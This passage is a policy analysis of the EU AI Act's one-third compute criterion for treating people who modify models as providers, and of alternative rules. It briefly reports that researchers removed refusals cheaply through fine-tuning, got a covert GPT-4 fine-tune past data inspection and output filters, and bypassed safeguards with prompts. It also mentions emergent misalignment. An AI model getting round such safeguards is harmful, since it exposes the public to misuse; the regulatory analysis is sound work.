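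Even a threshold of zero would not make everyone who modifies a model a provider. A provider must place the model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Uploading a model to a public repository can count, but removing a model's safeguards and keeping it on one's own computer does not, because nobody else receives it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the main concern, and many of them would have no reason to publish their modified models.

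### Other cheap changes

Modifiers can also make a model more capable with little training. Critics can make this argument about both tiers without settling what systemic risk means, because paragraph 62 names capabilities directly. Technology's Legal Edge describes institutions that quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open-weight models by fine-tuning them on datasets that were not particularly large. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

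Pistillo and Villalobos tried to work out where fine-tuning becomes retraining under another name. They were writing about a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. They started from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which measured how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. In the form they use, error is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is compute. Random variation in the error is around 1 per cent, so they looked for an improvement of 2 per cent to be reasonably sure that it was real:

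(1 / 0.98)^(1 / 0.15) ≈ 1.144

An extra 14.4 per cent of compute is therefore the smallest increase with a detectable effect. They rounded it up to 15 per cent and proposed that fine-tuning above that level, whether done all at once or in stages, should count towards the US threshold. By the same formula, the Commission's extra third lowers the error by about 4 per cent, roughly twice the smallest detectable improvement. This makes the one-third figure look less arbitrary as a measure of general capability.

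The formula assumes, however, that the extra compute is used for more training of the same general kind. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general capabilities, but they note exceptions, including a technique that greatly improved performance on particular tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. Their 15 per cent threshold would miss those cases. It would also miss the removal of safeguards, which they did not intend it to catch. They wanted to exclude ordinary fine-tuning, including the kind that aligns a model with human preferences.

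Tools and prompts require no training. A developer can connect a model to a search engine, write a program that lets it work through a long task in steps, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that developers can usually make up for about a hundred times less training compute by using a hundred to a thousand times more compute than is optimal when running the model. Prompts can also get around safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite studies in which researchers did this to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

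The criterion misses these cases because nobody has modified the model. The European Commission says in paragraph 66 that modifications typically involve training on additional data, and a prompt changes no parameters. Endal and colleagues describe two companies that used this reasoning to conclude that they were not providers of a general-purpose model. One sells a platform of chatbots built on GPT-4, with its own prompts and access to customers' documents. The other, Unique AI, builds software agents for banks and insurers by similar means. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 comparison of compute thresholds, found no regime that attaches duties to the compute used in running a model. Lowering the one-third fraction would not bring these cases within the criterion, since they involve no training compute.

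## Who is responsible below the threshold, and what could replace it

The best defence of the one-third criterion is that the original provider is already responsible for small modifications. The European Commission argues that original providers cannot foresee the effects of large modifications. This implies that they can foresee the effects of smaller ones and must cover them in their own risk assessments. If so, the rules already cover modifications that use little compute to remove safeguards.

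The inference does not always hold, since small modifications can also have effects that nobody foresaw. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025), point to "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. But the deliberate removal of refusals, the modification that worries critics most, is foreseeable. The defence holds for it as long as the original provider's duties do extend to it.

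### What the original provider has to plan for

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) is the part of the voluntary Code of Practice that covers models with systemic risk. It lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails as a possible source of that risk. Companies that sign the Code commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and must take into account how they release the model.

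If a company's case for release depends on a safeguard, it has to test that safeguard against such attacks. Its testers need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and they must be as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. The company must also leave a safety margin in case someone bypasses or disables the safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it cannot release the model as planned.

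These commitments support the Commission's position, although words such as "appropriate" leave much to the company's judgement. After release, the company must give modifiers a way to report serious incidents and update its own risk report if an incident undermines the case for release. But the chapter does not make the original provider responsible for assessing each modified model that others publish.

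Orrick pointed out in September 2025 that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. The firm infers that the original provider is, even for changes it did not make. Its main concern is documentation. Fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks, but the modifier has no duty to tell the original provider, so the documentation may go out of date.

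Hacker and Holweg reach the opposite conclusion. In their example, an organisation uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. They argue that the original provider has no duties for the resulting chatbot, because it did not do the fine-tuning. Unless the organisation itself counts as a provider, nobody has to assess the chatbot or reduce its risks.

The Code suggests an answer between these two. The original provider has to consider in advance what modifiers might do, but nobody has to assess what a particular modifier has done if the modification falls below the threshold.

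### Closed and open-weight models

The original provider has the most control when customers fine-tune a closed model through the provider's interface. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the provider charges for the fine-tuning, keeps the new model on its own infrastructure, and charges again when the customer uses it. The provider can therefore screen customers, inspect their data, test the result and cut off access. Because the provider controls the parameters, the Commission might decide that the provider made the modification, in which case the one-third criterion would not apply.

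These controls can fail. Williams and colleagues note that the researchers who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 got past both the inspection of their training data and the filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Stricter monitoring also creates a privacy problem if the provider stores customers' conversations for long periods. Still, a regulator would know which company to approach, and that company could switch the model off.

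The provider of an open-weight model that carries systemic risk can act mainly before release. Afterwards it cannot screen the people who modify the model or take back their copies, and Williams and colleagues consider many possible duties on original providers impractical for open models. The Code therefore offers staged access as one possible safeguard, where a company initially limits access to vetted users and withholds the parameters.

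A provider that plans to publish a model's parameters should assume that someone will remove the refusals, and ask whether the risk would still be acceptable. OpenAI examined much the same question when it tested maliciously fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models. If the risk would be acceptable, a person who later removes the refusals creates no risk that the provider overlooked. But the Commission's defence depends on the provider's forecast, because a modifier below the threshold has no duty to act even if the provider was wrong or fine-tuning methods improve.

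Contracts help only a little. Orrick advises providers to require reports of modifications, reserve audit rights and restrict what licensees may change. Such terms may work with business customers, but someone who wants an unrestricted model can ignore the licence. Providers of free and open-source models in the lower tier could also lose their exemption from the documentation duties by imposing such terms, though the Commission allows narrow restrictions for safety reasons. Providers of models with systemic risk do not have that exemption, so they lose nothing under the Act by forbidding the removal of safeguards.

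The foreseeability argument fails for open-weight models without systemic-risk status because their providers have no duty to assess or reduce systemic risk, even when a modification is predictable. If someone publishes an uncensored version of the 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example, neither that person nor the original provider has any safety duties under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

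That follows from the legislators' decision to regulate only the most capable models for safety. The decision is easy to defend for weak models but harder to defend for models just short of 10^25 FLOP. Hacker and Holweg supported the April rule for such models because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the upper tier by dividing development among several firms. That rule has since been dropped.

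### What provider status would achieve

If everyone who removes safeguards became a provider, the effects would be very different in the two tiers. In the upper tier, the duty to mitigate systemic risks could in practice require them to restore equivalent safeguards or not publish the model.

In the lower tier, provider status would mostly create paperwork. Someone who published an uncensored 8-billion-parameter model under a free and open-source licence would need a copyright policy and a summary of the fine-tuning data, neither of which would make the model safer.

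Provider status depends on commercial supply, so it can cover some internal uses, such as a process essential to a service for customers, but not a model that someone keeps for private misuse. People who intend harm are unlikely to notify the Commission or arrange an evaluation. Williams and colleagues expect that some legitimate developers would also ignore the rules if they lacked the money to comply or thought enforcement unlikely.

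The main benefit would be that the Commission could act directly against a modifier who operates openly. It could, for example, order a company to withdraw a version of an advanced model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. Other people might already have copies, but withdrawal would at least stop the company from promoting and distributing that version.

Other parts of the Act apply regardless of how much compute a modifier used. The bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025, and the transparency rules for chatbots and generated content since August 2026 (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider. Retraining can count as such a modification only if it was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment (*One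 Checkpoint, Many Runs*, 2026). The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and a general chatbot without safeguards would often fall outside them. Hacker and Holweg's hate-speech chatbot, for instance, is not a high-risk system.

Liability law could fill some of the gap. The guidelines do not apply to liability law, so courts need not use the one-third criterion to decide who pays for harm. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may be liable for defects. But liability arises only after harm occurs, and Williams and colleagues warn that victims may struggle to prove that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm.

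A criminal offence may be more useful than provider status against people who intend harm. Williams and colleagues cite a British bill from 2025 that would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for a case against a modifier to settle these questions. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that Hugging Face users reported alleged violations of the Act in the site's discussion threads, but did not check whether the allegations were true.

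### Alternatives to the one-third criterion

The main alternatives differ in how well they would catch people who remove safeguards using little compute, and in how much work they would create for everyone else.

| Alternative | Would it catch cheap removal of safeguards? | Effect on a harmless fine-tuner | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold plus a risk check | Yes, if the modifier does the check honestly | A check for every modification | A standard for the check |
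| Test of behavioural change | Yes, if it measures refusals as well as abilities | Tests of the original and modified models | Agreed tests and a cut-off |
| Trigger for knowingly removing safeguards | Yes | Very little | A definition of a significant alteration |
| More duties for original providers | Often for closed models, but only before release for open ones | Possible screening and limits on fine-tuning | Stricter rules for original providers |
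| Designation of a single model | Not by itself | None, unless they modify that model | Evidence of high-impact capabilities |

Hacker and Holweg propose the first of these. They reject a rule that would treat every fine-tune as substantial until tests proved otherwise, because many modifiers could not afford the tests. They would keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured check for major risks based on a method engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. A modifier would normally become a provider if the modification exceeded the compute threshold or the check found a major risk. The check would usually clear fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data, but not fine-tuning on hate speech.

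Anyone who deliberately removes safeguards would already know the check's answer. The check would work less well for emergent misalignment, which Hacker and Holweg use as an argument against relying on compute. If the change in behaviour is unexpected, a modifier who only thinks through the likely consequences may miss it too, and would need to test the model to find it.

Hacker and Holweg's proposal also covers much ordinary fine-tuning. In one example, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports that contain personal data, and the model then falsely accuses someone of a crime. They would treat the company as a provider because the check should have revealed that risk. A narrower version that covered only increases in systemic risk would fit the existing significant-change test better and affect far fewer people.

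Hacker and Holweg also suggest keeping the original model so that investigators can run the same test on both versions. If the original behaves properly, the fault probably lies with the modifier. But when a modifier has removed safeguards, this comparison would tend to clear the original provider even if the safeguards were very easy to remove. This case would need one of the exceptions that Hacker and Holweg allow for foreseeable misuse.

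A test of behavioural change would not need such predictions. The distance measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed would first have to include propensities, such as the tendency to refuse. The Code already contains a better starting point, a rule that lets providers skip some work on a model that is about as safe as one they have already assessed. The new model must create no materially different risk scenarios and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in systemic risk.

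A model stripped of its refusals could pass the benchmark condition but would probably fail the last one, so the Code's comparison suits this purpose much better than the benchmark-only test in the industry paper.

The time and compute needed would depend on what the modifier had to measure. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports that a full audit of the fine-tuning methods studied takes minutes to hours of compute. Under the Code, by contrast, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. A simple comparison of refusal rates should take closer to hours than weeks, but it would not show how much harm the unrestricted model could do.

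Williams and colleagues propose a more targeted rule that would cover only people who modify an already regulated model. It would apply if they intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards significantly. It would also apply if they had other reasons to believe that their modification could create unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer or a large increase in dangerous capabilities.

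They also mention heavy use of compute as a possible warning sign, such as a tenth of the threshold for regulating the original model. For the EU's upper tier, that would be 10^24 FLOP, or about 420 billion tokens for the 400-billion-parameter model in the worked example. This is a twelfth of that model's one-third threshold. A fine-tune on 10 million tokens would still fall short by a factor of about 40,000, but the trigger for safeguards would catch it.

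Modifiers covered by the rule would have to register and show either that they had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had taken effective measures against it. Williams and colleagues would exempt them if the original developer had shown that the model could not pose unacceptable risk even without safeguards. This exemption fits the foreseeability argument, because modifiers would have duties only where the original assessment had relied on the safeguards.

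The Commission could probably add a trigger for safeguards to its guidelines without changing the Act, since paragraph 62 already covers significant changes in systemic risk. But the guidelines cannot replace the duties in Article 55 with lighter ones. A registration scheme like the one Williams and colleagues describe would need legislation.

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and require original developers to assess and limit the risks of modification, then add rules for modifiers if serious harm continued. Original developers might have to vet customers, monitor fine-tuning or block especially large modifications, such as those using more than 10 per cent of the original compute. That limit would not stop people from removing safeguards, which takes little compute. Strict duties could also lead developers to forbid all modifications, which would give them more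 power over the businesses that depend on their models.

Designation is better suited to gaps in the upper tier. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) considers a protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the amount that triggers the presumption. The Commission could still designate the model if it found that the model had high-impact capabilities. Designation would give the original provider safety duties, but it would not make someone who later modified the model its provider. Most small uncensored models could not be designated, because they lack high-impact capabilities.

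### The burden on harmless fine-tuners

The main argument against replacing the one-third criterion is that there are a great many fine-tuners and most of them do nothing dangerous. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues put the number of models on Hugging Face at more than 900,000, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted just over 3 million model repositories created by early September 2026. Even a short check becomes expensive in total when so many people have to do it, and small firms have the least money and expertise for it.

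Many uploaders may not assess their own obligations at all. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched about 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications, more than a million discussions, and 73 million records of changes. Excluding non-English records, they found only about 1,500 explicit references to the AI Act. Statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible, sometimes naming downstream users, and rarely described how anyone had complied. Developers can comply with a law without mentioning it, but these results give little reason to expect careful self-assessment from millions of uploaders.

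Enforcement would also be difficult, because even a 100-person safety unit at the AI Office could not review every fine-tune. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the unit to grow to that size even though they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have upper-tier duties.

These are strong objections to a general risk check or a compulsory test of behavioural change. They are much weaker against a trigger for people who knowingly remove safeguards from a model with systemic risk, because almost all fine-tuners could ignore it. The difficult cases would involve people with good reasons to alter safeguards, such as a company that wants a medical model to stop refusing legitimate questions about poisons. Safety researchers also use models without safeguards, but they would not become providers if they kept those models in the laboratory. The Commission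 would still have to explain what counts as a significant alteration, but that is a much smaller task than assessing every modification.
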